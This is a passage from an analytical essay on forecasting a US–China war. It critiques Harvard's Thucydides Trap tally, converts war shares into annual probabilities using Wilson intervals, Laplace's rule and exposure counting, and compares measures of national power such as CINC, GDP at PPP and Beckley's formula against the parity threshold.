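Hui explains the same peace differently, arguing that Chinese rulers repeatedly tried to conquer Vietnam and Korea and stopped when the attempts failed. Vietnamese forces defeated the Song, the Mongol Yuan, the Ming and the Qing. In 1427 the Ming gave up Vietnam and withdrew 86,000 troops after a long guerrilla war, and the court largely stopped regarding it as a lost province. The Confucian bureaucracy that Vietnam had borrowed from China helped it raise and supply the armies that kept China out. On this view, rulers stayed at peace because they remembered how much they had lost in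 earlier wars, and the rituals of rank gave both sides a dignified way to stop fighting.

Kang can cite 1598 as evidence that an agreed ranking of states restrained China, since Chinese troops controlled much of Korea and went home within about a year. Hui answers that the Ming were too exhausted to stay. Her explanation fits the timing of the wars better, because each new dynasty tended to attack and then give up, whereas an agreed ranking should have restrained the first emperors as much as the later ones. It would also apply more easily to the United States and China, which have no agreed ranking but could certainly hurt each other. However, the memory of failure fades, and China invaded Vietnam again in 1979.

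### Other systems of rival states

China before its unification in 221 BC shows that long struggles among similar states also occurred outside Europe. Hui's *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) compares China in the centuries before unification with Europe from 1495 to 1815. The Chinese states shared much of their elite culture but fought constantly. One state, Qin, reformed its army and taxation, split the coalitions against it and conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC. European rulers more often relied on loans and mercenaries, which weakened them, and none conquered all their rivals.

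The historian Arthur Eckstein reached a compatible conclusion about Rome in *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006). He argued that Rome was no more aggressive than its main rivals, all of which were heavily militarised states in a system with almost no effective international law. Rome fought Carthage, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, but stayed on friendly terms with Ptolemaic Egypt for more than two centuries. In Eckstein's account, Macedon and the Seleucids sought to take Egypt's possessions because it was weak shortly before 200 BC, and Greek states under threat asked Rome for help. In this account, as in Kang and Ma's account of the Manchus, the sudden weakness of one power is as dangerous as the rise of another.

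Rome went to war in three of four cases, or three of three if Egypt was too friendly to count as a rival. Neither figure deserves much weight. Rome and Qin are famous because they won, and a sample of history's most successful conquerors will contain many wars.

"Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" (2007), by William Wohlforth and co-authors, uses eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years to test whether states combine to stop any one of them from dominating. Kang, Hui and Eckstein were among the co-authors, so it isn't an independent check on their work. It found that states often fail to do this, and that the cases contradict any theory in which international systems tend towards balance. This suggests that Europe's long run of unresolved rivalries was only one possible pattern, but the study doesn't report what share of rivalries ended in war.

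The political scientist Douglas Lemke tested Organski's theory outside the great powers in *Regions of War and Peace* (2002). He divided South America, the Middle East, the Far East and Africa into local hierarchies, each with a dominant state and possible challengers. Parity and dissatisfaction generally went with a higher risk of war there too, though the pattern was weaker in Africa, where wars between states were rarer than the theory implied. The link between parity and war is therefore not confined to Europe. But Lemke inferred dissatisfaction partly from unusual military build-ups, which states also undertake when they already expect to fight. And his cases are modern states with European-style borders and sovereignty, so they can't show whether the link would hold under a different kind of international order.

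| Body of cases | Wars | Cases | War share | Can it be counted as Harvard counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard cases with only European powers | 9 | 11 | 81.8% | Yes |
| Harvard's other cases | 3 | 5 | 60.0% | Yes |
| Harvard's list plus the Mongol, Imjin and Manchu wars | 15 | 19 | 78.9% | Yes, though Kang and Ma would object |
| The same, plus China's overtaking of Japan | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | Doubtful, because of the American alliance |
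| Harvard's list plus Qin's rise as a single case | 13 | 17 | 76.5% | Roughly |
| Harvard's list plus Rome's four relationships | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | Roughly, but Rome is a selected winner |
| Kang's Sinicized states, 1368–1841 | 2, or 3 for Hui | – | – | No: it counts wars over time, mostly between unequal states |
| Wohlforth and co-authors' eight systems | – | – | – | No: the outcome is balance or dominance |
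| Lemke's regions | – | – | – | No: it compares the risk for different pairs |

### Which setting the United States and China resemble

At a talk described in CISAC's *Beyond Power Transitions* (2025), Ma argued that the threat of a US–China war from power transition is lower than people often recognise. Some of the European conditions are missing, since the two countries share no border, neither claims the other's homeland, and they have no royal inheritance to fight over. Kang adds that China's neighbours have long lived beside a much stronger China and do not want to join an American coalition to contain it. In a more sceptical discussion, the JNU IR Society noted that military spending in the region had fallen as a share of GDP but risen in absolute terms, and that several neighbours had maritime disputes with China.

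Even if Kang is right about the neighbours, his evidence mostly concerns China's relations with weaker states. It is relevant to whether China would start a regional war that drew in the United States, but much less so to how two comparable powers treat each other. Neither Washington nor Beijing accepts the lower rank, so their relationship lacks the common conjecture that Ma and Kang credit with keeping East Asia peaceful. By Ma and Kang's definition, relations without one "can be unstable regardless of the distribution of material capabilities".

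In this respect, today's situation is closer to Europe's, or to China's before 221 BC. Taiwan is the contested territory. Kang told ChinaTalk that the island's status would be easy to settle if governments stopped insisting that only nation-states are legitimate, an idea he traces to Europe, but he conceded that they won't stop.

The US and China have no shared land border or dynastic claims on each other, which is a reason to lower the 75% war rate somewhat. Harvard's five less European cases suggest a rate of 60%, but a different outcome in one of them would change that figure by 20 percentage points.

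## Turning a tally into an annual probability

The share of past transitions that ended in war, whether 75%, 60% or something lower, has no time period attached. To estimate the chance of a US–China war within 10 or 25 years, a forecaster has to assume how many years that risk is spread over, and the result depends heavily on this assumption.

### The conversion

Suppose that a share *w* of rivalries ends in war within *T* years, and that the hazard rate *h* is the same every year. As with the boilers, *w* then equals 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Solving for *h* gives

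*h* = 1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>

With Harvard's *w* of 0.75, the results are:

| If 75% of rivalries go to war within | Chance per year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 4.5% | 37% | 69% |
| 50 years | 2.7% | 24% | 50% |
| 100 years | 1.4% | 13% | 29% |

Dividing 75% by the number of years understates the annual probability. For a 50-year period, it gives 1.5% a year, which compounds to only 53%.

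A forecaster also cannot lengthen *T* and keep the 75%, because a longer window includes more wars. Harvard codes Portugal and Spain as peaceful because of their 1494 treaty. But Levy's list of great powers' wars since 1495, which the political scientist Joshua Goldstein reprints in *Data Analysis 3*, includes a Spanish–Portuguese war that began in 1579. If the window starts in 1492, when Spain completed its conquest of Granada, that war falls outside a 50-year window but inside a 100-year one. A 100-year window therefore includes at least 13 wars in 16 cases, which raises the annual figure from 1.4% to 1.7%.

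### How much 16 cases can tell

A forecast depends on how likely such rivalries are to end in war, but luck also affected the count of 12 wars in 16 cases. This is true even if Allison's team found every case, as it set out to do, and the record has no sampling error. The total would be 11 if a few different decisions had prevented war in 1914, or 13 if a few had led to war during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

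The Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is a way to allow for that luck. It contains every underlying share that could have produced 12 wars without much of a coincidence. Suppose the true share were 50%. Sixteen cases would then yield eight wars on average, give or take a standard deviation of two, so 12 would be two standard deviations too many. If the true share were 90%, the average would be 14.4 and the standard deviation 1.2, so 12 would be two standard deviations too few. A 95% interval conventionally stops at 1.96 standard deviations. Both shares therefore fall just outside it, and it runs from about 51% to 90%. For *n* cases, an observed share *w* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

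[*w* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The "95%" means that about 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true share, provided the cases are independent and share the same underlying risk.

With a 50-year window, the lowest and highest shares convert to 1.4% and 4.5% a year. This range happens to be as wide as the one in the table above, which fixes the share and varies only the window. A forecaster who is unsure of both the share and the window has to allow for anything from about 0.7% to 7.3% a year.

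Another approach starts from a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each possible share seemed before anyone looked at the cases. A uniform prior treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 12 wars in 16 cases, the average of the updated beliefs is 72%. The arithmetic is Laplace's rule of succession: after *s* wars in *n* cases, the chance that the next case ends in war is

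(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The rule of succession adds one imaginary war and one imaginary peace to the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, and, as the philosopher John Norton recounts, he expressed the answer as a bet.

The imaginary cases stop us from concluding that an event is impossible because it hasn't happened yet. But the uniform prior is itself an assumption. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this prior makes a probability below 0.01% no more likely than one between 34.56% and 34.57%, although many processes succeed only in rare circumstances. The assumption hardly affects an estimate based on 16 cases, but it greatly affects one based on two.

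### Dates, unfinished cases and shared wars

Harvard has no rule for when a rivalry begins, and historians, who know the outcome, tend to start it with the quarrel that led to the fighting. The Belfer Center's history of France and the Habsburgs starts the contest with Charles's election as emperor in 1519, two years before war began in 1521. Sweden's war came 40 years after its army began to grow in 1590, but 13 years after its victory over Russia in 1617. An earlier start date isn't always better. If the French case started in 1495, it would open with a war, because Levy's list has France fighting Spain and Austria that year. A forecaster needs a rule that someone could have applied at the time, such as starting in the year the challenger's output first passed a fixed percentage of the leader's.

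With start dates in hand, it is better to drop *T* and count exposure, the number of years in which each rivalry could have produced its first war:

*h* = number of first wars ÷ total years of exposure

Suppose, for illustration, that the 12 rivalries that ended in war lasted an average of 20 years before the fighting, and that the four peaceful ones lasted an average of 40. That makes 12 wars in 400 years of exposure, a hazard rate of 3% a year. Dating the start of every rivalry ten years earlier adds 160 years and cuts the rate to 2.1%, with no change to the list of wars. End dates also matter, because exposure ends at the first war. The Ottoman row runs to 1699, but the years after its first war should not be counted.

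Counting exposure also solves the problem of unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored. If a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, the trial can credit the treatment only with the years observed, not with a cure. Harvard scores the rivalry between reunified Germany and its neighbours as a peace, although it lists the rivalry as running "to present". It leaves out the US–China rivalry, which has also produced some years without war. An estimate should add the peaceful years so far from both rivalries to the exposure and record no outcome for either.

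The full 75% is too high for a rivalry that is still under way, because part of the window has already passed without war. If the US–China rivalry began around 2010 and the window is 50 years, 34 years remain after 2026. Assuming a constant annual probability, the chance of war in those 34 years is 61%.

The annual risk of war need not be constant. In Organski's theory, war is most likely near parity, so a 50-year transition could have 40 quiet years at 1% a year and ten years around parity at 9.4%. The chance of war over the whole transition would be 75%, the same as at a steady 2.7% a year. But the chance would be about 10% in a quiet decade and 63% in the decade around parity, whereas the steady rate gives 24% for both. A forecaster who accepts Organski's theory therefore has to establish where the two countries are in the transition before using the tally.

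A rate can also fall over time without any pair of states becoming safer. If half of all rivalries have a 10% chance of war each year and the other half have a 0.5% chance, the average starts at 5.25%. After 30 years, nearly all the dangerous pairs have fought, and the average among those still at peace is about 0.9%. A long peace is therefore some evidence that a pair was among the safer ones from the start.

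The last problem is that one war can appear as several cases. The Second World War accounts for two of Harvard's 12 wars, one for Germany and one for Japan. The two governments made separate decisions to fight, but Germany's conquest of France and the Netherlands left their Asian colonies exposed, which made expansion more tempting to Japan. Counting them as one case gives 11 wars in 15 cases, or 73%.

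Other rows are linked too. After the Habsburgs defeated Francis I of France in 1525, he sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan, who invaded Hungary the next year. Harvard counts the French and Ottoman contests with the Habsburgs separately. In *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983, reissued in 2014), Levy found that, in general, war was most likely while another war was already under way, and that this effect vanished once the first war ended.

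Merging cases hardly changes the share, but the links between cases make it less certain. If the 16 cases carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the Wilson interval around 75% widens to 44%–92%.

### How the choice of class moves the answer

Harvard's list has two cases from after 1945, the Cold War and reunified Germany, and neither ended in war. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, that a third such rivalry would end in war. That figure comes almost entirely from the prior, not from evidence about the nuclear age. The rule gives 50% before any cases are counted, and the two peaceful cases lower that to 25%. The Wilson interval for no wars in two cases runs from 0% to 66%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that the rule typically overstates the chance of unprecedented events, because it starts by assuming a 50% chance that they happen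 on the first trial.

The table below applies Laplace's rule and a 50-year window to several versions of the list. The audit of Harvard's cases includes every version except the one that merges the Second World War entries.

| Class of cases | Wars | Cases | Chance by Laplace's rule | Per year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional contests | 8 | 9 | 82% | 3.4% | 29% | 57% |
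| Harvard's full list | 12 | 16 | 72% | 2.5% | 23% | 47% |
| Second World War merged | 11 | 15 | 71% | 2.4% | 22% | 46% |
| Contests with a global domain | 4 | 7 | 56% | 1.6% | 15% | 33% |
| Harvard's cases since 1945 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 0.6% | 6% | 13% |
| Cases since about 1950, with Harvard's candidates | 1 | 7 | 22% | 0.5% | 5% | 12% |

The ten-year probability ranges from 5% to 29%, depending mostly on whether we use recent or older cases. Two cases, or even seven, are too few to show whether nuclear weapons justify relying on the recent ones, so that question needs separate evidence.

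Laplace's rule also depends on what counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show this with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Someone who treats the decade as a single trial puts the chance of another decade without one at 67%. Someone who treats it as ten yearly trials puts it at 52%. To remove the dependence on units, they propose that after *S* events in *T* years, the chance of no event in the next *t* years is

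(1 + *t*/*T*)<sup>−(*S* + 1)</sup>

The two post-1945 rivalries together provide about 80 years of exposure, 44 from the Cold War and 36 from Germany since 1990. With no wars in 80 years, the formula gives an 11% chance of war within ten years, about twice the 6% in the table. Both calculations use the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from the priors.

Sevilla and Erdil add a correction for counts that start at the first known event. That event was certain to fall inside the period, so it carries no information about the rate, and the exponent becomes −*S*. The correction applies when the class contains only the United States and China, because the count starts with China's entry into the Korean War in October 1950. With one war in 76 years, the formula gives a 12% chance of another within ten years and a 25% chance within 25 years. This estimate is very crude, and Sevilla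 and Erdil say their rule gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

### Wars per century from Levy's list

Counting wars over calendar time avoids the need to date rivalries. Levy's list has 119 wars that involved at least one great power between 1495 and 1975. Of these, 64 were great-power wars, with great powers on both sides. Grouping the 64 by start year gives the following rates.

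| Period | Great-power wars begun | Rate per century | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 26 | 92% |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 17 | 82% |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 10 | 63% |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 5 | 39% |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 7 | 48% |
| Whole period | 64 | 13 | 74% |

The last column comes from the Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If *λ* is the average number of wars per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. In the mid-twentieth century, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars follow this pattern. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tested his claim with modern methods and COW's data and found it largely correct, with some caveats. That result covers wars between states of every size. Great-power wars did not occur at a constant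 rate over five centuries, since they were about five times as frequent in the sixteenth century as in the nineteenth.

An average over the whole period can therefore mislead. In a 1991 calculation that Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, quote, Levy put the chance of no war among the great powers from 1945 to 1989 at about 0.5%, given the experience of the past five centuries. That corresponds to a rate of about 12 wars a century. At the nineteenth century's rate of five, the same 44 years of peace would have had a chance of 11%, which is nothing extraordinary. (Both figures ignore the Korean War.)

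The definition of a great power also affects the count. Levy dates Japan's membership from 1905, so his list does not treat the Russo-Japanese War as a great-power war. Siverson and Ward follow COW, which dates Japan's membership from 1895, so they include it. For the years since 1816, Levy's list has nine great-power wars and theirs has ten, but only eight are on both. Levy's list has five for the twentieth century, but his later *War and Peace* (2002) gives a total of three.

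Some published figures measure the share of time the great powers spent at war, which is a poor guide to how often wars begin because one long war can raise it more than several short ones. *The Past and Future of War* puts that share at 95% in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and 29% from 1815 to 1914. According to Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, counting only the very largest wars lowers the rate to one or two a century, but scholars disagree about which wars qualify. *War/Hegemony Debate 2*, another chapter by Goldstein, reports that the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein counts three since 1494 and the political scientist George Modelski counts five.

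### From the whole system to one pair

Levy's rate is the chance that a war begins among any of the great powers, whether or not one of them is rising, so the risk of war between the United States and China is only part of it. The size of that part depends on the number of pairs of powers. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* powers, so eight powers make 28 pairs.

Siverson and Ward count dyad-years, in which each pair of major powers contributes one unit for every year of observation. They count 1,476 dyad-years for 1816–1913 and 628 for 1947–2000. (The second total should be 638, because their table gives 41 years times ten pairs as 400 instead of 410.) Their list of pairs that fought has seven entries for the earlier period. In the later period three pairs fought, all in Korea: China against the United States, Britain and France. The rate in both periods is therefore about 0.47% per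 pair per year, or about 5% over ten years and 11% over 25.

Siverson and Ward find that a war between major powers has occurred about once every two decades since 1816, which implies a probability of roughly 5% a year across the whole system. The probability for a single pair is about a tenth of that, or 0.5% a year.

The pair rate is too low as an average for the past two centuries, because those two periods skip 1914–46 and therefore both world wars. Adding the world wars brings back the problem of dependence in a worse form. Germany and Austria-Hungary each fought six other major powers between 1914 and 1918, so the First World War counts as one war but 12 warring pairs. The rate also averages over friends and enemies. Britain and the United States were one of the pairs for most of the twentieth century, and their risk of war is a poor guide to the risk between the United States and China.

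With a 50-year window, the full Harvard list gives a war probability of about 2.5% a year, more than five times the rate for the average pair of states. The Harvard list covers only rivals, and its estimate is too high if it favours rivalries that led to war. The average rate is too low for two states with a quarrel, because it includes many pairs that had none.

### A checklist for published conversions

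- **Event.** What size of war counts, and does the figure describe wars beginning or years with a war in progress?
- **Who fights.** Is it the chance of a war anywhere among the great powers, or between two named states?
- **Window.** Over how many years did the original share apply? If the source gives only "per case", the annual figure rests on a guess, and the author should show results for at least two other guesses.
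- **Arithmetic.** Does the annual rate compound back to the original share? A rate made by dividing the share by the number of years will not.
- **Start and end dates.** Could someone have applied the dating rule before knowing whether war came, and does exposure stop at the first war?
- **Unfinished cases.** Do rivalries still in progress add their peaceful years without counting as peaceful outcomes?
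- **Shape of the risk.** Does the author assume a constant rate, and if the danger peaks near parity, where in the transition is the present case?
- **Shared wars.** How many separate wars lie behind the cases, and does the interval allow for the overlap?
- **Prior.** With few cases, or no wars at all, how far does the answer move under a different prior?
- **Class.** What would the nearest rival list of cases give? If the answer changes several-fold, a figure with a decimal point is too precise.

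## Measuring national power and deciding whether the US–China case is a transition

A rate of war drawn from past transitions applies to the United States and China only if they are in one, and that depends on how strong each is. For 2024, one well-known measure puts China at about 190% of American strength and another puts it at about 10%. The measures differ because they use different ideas of what makes a state strong, not because the data are bad, so a forecaster has to know what each one includes before using it.

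The comparisons below use rounded figures for 2024. Using data a year or two newer would shift most of the percentages by a few points, far less than switching measures does.

### Counting people, steel and soldiers

COW's own measure of strength is CINC, the Composite Index of National Capability. It combines six things: how many people a state has, how many of them live in cities, how much iron and steel it makes, how much energy it uses, how large its armed forces are and what it spends on them. For each of these, COW divides a state's amount by the world total. The state's score is the average of its six shares:

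CINC = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> + *s*<sub>4</sub> + *s*<sub>5</sub> + *s*<sub>6</sub>) ÷ 6

A state would score 1 on the index only if it had all the world's people, soldiers and steel mills. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to *cow_nmc*, in the documentation for the peacesciencer statistics package. Because the index measures each state's share of the world total, it can compare states in 1816 with states today, even though the world now makes far more steel.

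The newest edition of the Correlates of War (COW) dataset, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, stops at 2022, so the table below is a rough reconstruction for 2024. It uses figures from the United Nations, the World Steel Association, the Energy Institute and two defence institutes, IISS and SIPRI, whose counting rules differ slightly from COW's.

| Component | China's share of world total | US share of world total |
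|---|---|---|
| Total population | 17% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 53% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 27% | 16% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| Military expenditure | 12% | 37% |
| Average (CINC) | 23% | 12% |

China's score is therefore about 190% of America's, but only 125% if steel is excluded. In the nineteenth century, steel output was a fair guide to how many guns, rails and warships a country could make, but much of China's recent output has gone into apartment blocks.

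A single entry can substantially change a country's score on the index. Correlates of War once corrected a typing error in its figure for Russian soldiers in 2000, which cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

The index also fits recent history poorly. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kyungkook Kang and colleagues, 2021) finds that CINC "grossly exaggerates" Soviet strength before 1990, because the Soviet government put so much of a smaller economy into its armed forces. CINC also has China passing the United States in 1995, a date few people would defend. The paper ranks CINC as the least effective measure it reviewed. Jacek Kugler, who co-wrote the paper, developed power transition theory with Organski. Part of the paper's test is whether a measure matches what experts already expect, which is a weak test because experts can be wrong about who is strong.

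### GDP and what a dollar buys

Organski preferred national output as a measure of power, reasoning that a government can turn money into soldiers and weapons when it needs them. The Association for Asian Studies points out that the size of an economy also helps determine budgets for foreign aid and public diplomacy, and that warnings of a US–China Thucydides Trap are based on China's economic growth.

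At market exchange rates, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put American GDP in 2024 at about $29.2 trillion and China's at $18.7 trillion, or 64% of it. This is the right comparison for anything China must buy abroad, such as oil, but it moves with the currency markets. The ratio fell from about three-quarters in 2021 to 64% in 2024, mainly because of higher American inflation and a weaker yuan, even though China's real output grew faster than America's.

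Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for differences in prices between countries. Deaton and Heston (2010) explain in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts* that it measures how much local currency is needed to buy what one dollar buys in the United States, using prices that the International Comparison Program collects around the world. A haircut or a month of a soldier's labour costs much less in China, so this correction raises China's measured output to about $38.2 trillion, or 131% of America's. By this measure, Fisunoglu and colleagues find that China overtook the United States around 2015.

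PPP suits wages and locally made goods, but overstates how much China can buy on world markets. It also depends on price surveys, and new surveys can change the estimates abruptly. In 2007, a new round cut the World Bank's estimate of China's PPP output by about 40%, although the Chinese economy hadn't shrunk. And a parity for the whole of GDP may be wrong for the part that matters in a war. Deaton and Heston note that statisticians can also calculate parities for components such as investment or consumption. But a parity for weapons would need good price data, which nobody has for Chinese submarines.

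### Subtracting the cost of a large population

Total output treats a billion poor people as equal to a hundred million people who are ten times richer. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross measures mislead because they count a country's assets without its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, policed and cared for, which leaves less for competing with other states. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of his later book, describes how he uses GDP per head as a stand-in for efficiency and multiplies it by GDP:

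power = GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States. At PPP its score is therefore 1.31² ÷ 4.1, or about 41% of America's. At market exchange rates it is 0.64² ÷ 4.1, or 10%.

According to ISSF, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth share Beckley's view that total GDP overstates China's power. But the correction can be too strong. In this formula, a larger population only lowers the score for a given output, so China would more than triple its score if it lost a billion people and kept the same output. At market exchange rates, the formula also makes Switzerland about nine times as powerful as India.

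Surplus domestic product (SDP), which Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed in 2020, makes a gentler correction. It subtracts only what people need to survive, which they set at $3 a day in 2011 prices:

SDP = GDP at PPP − ($3 × 365 × population)

The subsistence threshold is about $4 per person per day at 2024 prices. Subtracting subsistence removes about $2.1 trillion from China's output and $0.5 trillion from America's, which leaves China's at 126% of America's. The subtraction matters much only in poor countries, where subsistence takes a large share of output, and China is no longer that poor. Fisunoglu and colleagues find a correlation of 0.98 between SDP and GDP in data since 1980.

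They also doubt its premise, because North Vietnam was much poorer than South Vietnam but mobilised its people far more effectively. They therefore prefer to multiply GDP by a score for political capacity, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how close a government comes to collecting the most tax it feasibly could with how long its people live. By this measure, China neared parity with the United States around 2019, partly because the American score fell after 2010. But a government may collect little tax because voters dislike taxes, even if it could raise far more in a war, as the United States did after 1941.

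### Counting what the armed forces have

A forecaster could compare military spending instead of economic output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion and estimated China's at $314 billion, or 31% of the American figure. Converting the Chinese budget at the PPP rate for the whole economy would raise that share to about 64%. That is probably too high, because the economy-wide rate includes services such as haircuts, which are cheaper in China relative to US prices than advanced weapons are.

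One year's budget also omits equipment that earlier budgets paid for. In 2023 the political scientist Mark Souva published a measure based on the weapons states have, called Material Military Power, which covers 1865 to 2019. Such a measure should reflect fighting strength better than steel production does, but it is hard to decide how to add up different weapons. China's navy has about 370 ships and submarines, roughly 125% of the American navy's total of just under 300. China has three aircraft carriers to America's 11, or 27%. In SIPRI's count of nuclear warheads in military stockpiles at the start of 2025, it had about 600 to America's 3,700, or 16%.

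Counts of equipment also leave out training, maintenance and combat experience. China's forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how well they would use their equipment.

### Which measures pick the winner

Nineteenth-century China is a hard test for any of these measures, because it was huge, poor and repeatedly defeated. Britain won the First Opium War of 1839–42 with an expeditionary force of about 20,000 men, and Japan won the war of 1894–95. The table applies three of the measures to Maddison's historical estimates for the years nearest these wars with Chinese figures.

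| War | China's GDP, compared with its opponent's | China's GDP × GDP per head, compared with its opponent's | China's surplus domestic product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to Britain, 1839–42 (data for 1850) | 3.9 times | About equal | None |
| Lost to Japan, 1894–95 (data for 1890) | 5.1 times | 2.7 times | None |

GDP is a very poor predictor of who won either war. Beckley's formula does better but still puts China level with Britain and well ahead of Japan. SDP correctly predicts both winners, since average Chinese income was below the subsistence line it uses, while British and Japanese incomes were above it. But a state that kept hundreds of thousands of men under arms can't literally have had a surplus of zero. Maddison's figures for China are also close to guesswork, and he gives the same income per head for 1820 and 1850.

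Two wars are too few to show which measure is best. Beckley tested his formula on great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years and found that it predicted the outcomes better than gross measures did. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, on a larger scale. The ratio is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores, so for China against the United States it is 23 ÷ (23 + 12), or 0.66. Carroll and Kenkel found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end.

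Carroll and Kenkel then used the same data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. CINC gives steel and soldiers equal weight in every case. For DOE, they used machine learning to find which combinations of resources went with which outcomes in past disputes. DOE was about ten times better than the capability ratio at predicting outcomes, which suggests that CINC's averaging discards much of the useful information in its raw data.

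The DOE score gives the chances of different dispute outcomes, so it can't express China's strength as a percentage of America's. Most of the disputes it is based on were small, and almost none involved two states as large as the US and China. For a US–China forecast, it is mainly useful as a warning about other studies. When Carroll and Kenkel re-ran a 2008 study by William Reed and co-authors with DOE scores, the conclusion reversed. In their version, conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement was much stronger than the other. That is hard to reconcile with Organski's claim that the danger peaks at parity, so a finding about parity may depend on how the researcher measured power.

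### The parity threshold

Power transition theorists usually say that parity begins when the challenger has 80% of the leader's strength. The usual source is *The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Kugler. Later work in the same school adds that parity ends when the challenger is 20% ahead. The 80% threshold is a convention that lets researchers code their cases, and nothing in the theory implies 80% rather than 70% or 90%.

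| Measure | China as a share of the United States, 2024 | Position by the 80–120% rule |
|---|---|---|
| CINC (reconstructed) | 190% | Far ahead |
| GDP at PPP | 131% | Ahead |
| Surplus domestic product | 126% | Ahead |
| GDP × political capacity | Near 100% around 2019 | Parity |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 64% | Below parity |
| GDP × GDP per head, at PPP | 41% | Far below |
| Military spending at market exchange rates | 31% | Far below |
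| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles | 16% | Far below |
| GDP × GDP per head, at market rates | 10% | Far below |

The same theory can therefore produce opposite forecasts, depending on how GDP is measured. At PPP, China's GDP passed 80% of the US level in about 2010 and 120% by the early 2020s. If PPP is the right measure and parity is the most dangerous time, the two countries have already passed through that period without a war. If market GDP is the right measure, the danger is still ahead or may never arrive, depending on China's future growth. A forecaster who uses PPP to show that China has caught up cannot consistently apply the risk for a challenger that is about to catch up.

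### Allies and distance

The table compares the two countries alone, but in Organski's theory the dominant state runs the international order with its allies. Adding Japan, South Korea and Australia to the American side lowers China's GDP from 64% to 51% of the American total at market rates, and from 131% to 93% at PPP. The PPP change moves China from above the range that counts as parity to near the middle of it. Whether to include these allies depends on whether they would fight. Japan hosts the American bases nearest to Taiwan and would find it hard to stay out of a war there. South Korea may be less likely to join because it also has to deter North Korea.

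Distance favours China. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a state's strength declines with distance from home. Taiwan is about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast and about 2,700 from Guam, the nearest large base on American soil. Fisunoglu and colleagues play down this effect because great powers can, or soon will, reach one another with nuclear weapons. But distance still makes it harder to deliver fuel, spare parts and fighter aircraft, which would matter most in a war over an island.

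Distance could shift the military balance near Taiwan in China's favor. Suppose China could use all of its forces there, and that spending at market exchange rates is a fair guide to strength. China would then reach 80% of American strength in the area if the United States could commit no more than 39% of its forces. With the Chinese budget converted at PPP instead, the United States could commit up to 80% of its forces and still face parity. American forces also have duties in Europe and the Middle East, so regional parity is plausible even though global military parity is a long way off.

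### What leaders believe

Governments act on how strong they think their rivals are, which may differ from all of these numbers. During his 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only a small number of them, but the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had already influenced budgets and threats.

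Disagreement about strength can be more dangerous than parity. In Fearon's model, suppose A believes it would win a war with probability 0.6, B puts A's chance at only 0.3, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stakes by fighting. A will then accept no less than 0.5 of the stakes, and B will offer no more than 0.4, so no settlement satisfies both. With measures of power this far apart, an official in Beijing who counts ships and an official in Washington who counts carriers could each believe their own side is ahead. War plans and private assessments would be better evidence of such beliefs than official statements, but outsiders rarely see them in time.

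### Whether this is a transition

The US–China case qualifies as a transition under Harvard's definition, since China's GDP at market exchange rates rose from about 7% of America's in 1990 to 64% in 2024. It also qualifies under any definition that counts the approach to parity as part of a transition.

If a transition requires parity in total resources, the US–China case qualifies when resources are measured at purchasing power parity, but not yet at market exchange rates. If it requires parity in wealth per person or in global military power, the case clearly does not qualify. In the western Pacific, the two countries are probably at or near military parity, though that judgement depends on how much of its strength the United States could bring to the region and on whether Japan would join in.

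Military strength near Taiwan deserves the most weight because the forecast is about fighting between American and Chinese forces, which is most likely to happen there. A forecaster can therefore classify the US–China case as a regional transition more confidently than as a global one. It is reasonable to compare the case with Harvard's set of rivalries, but not to assume that China has caught up with the United States as a world power.

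## Deciding whether China is still rising

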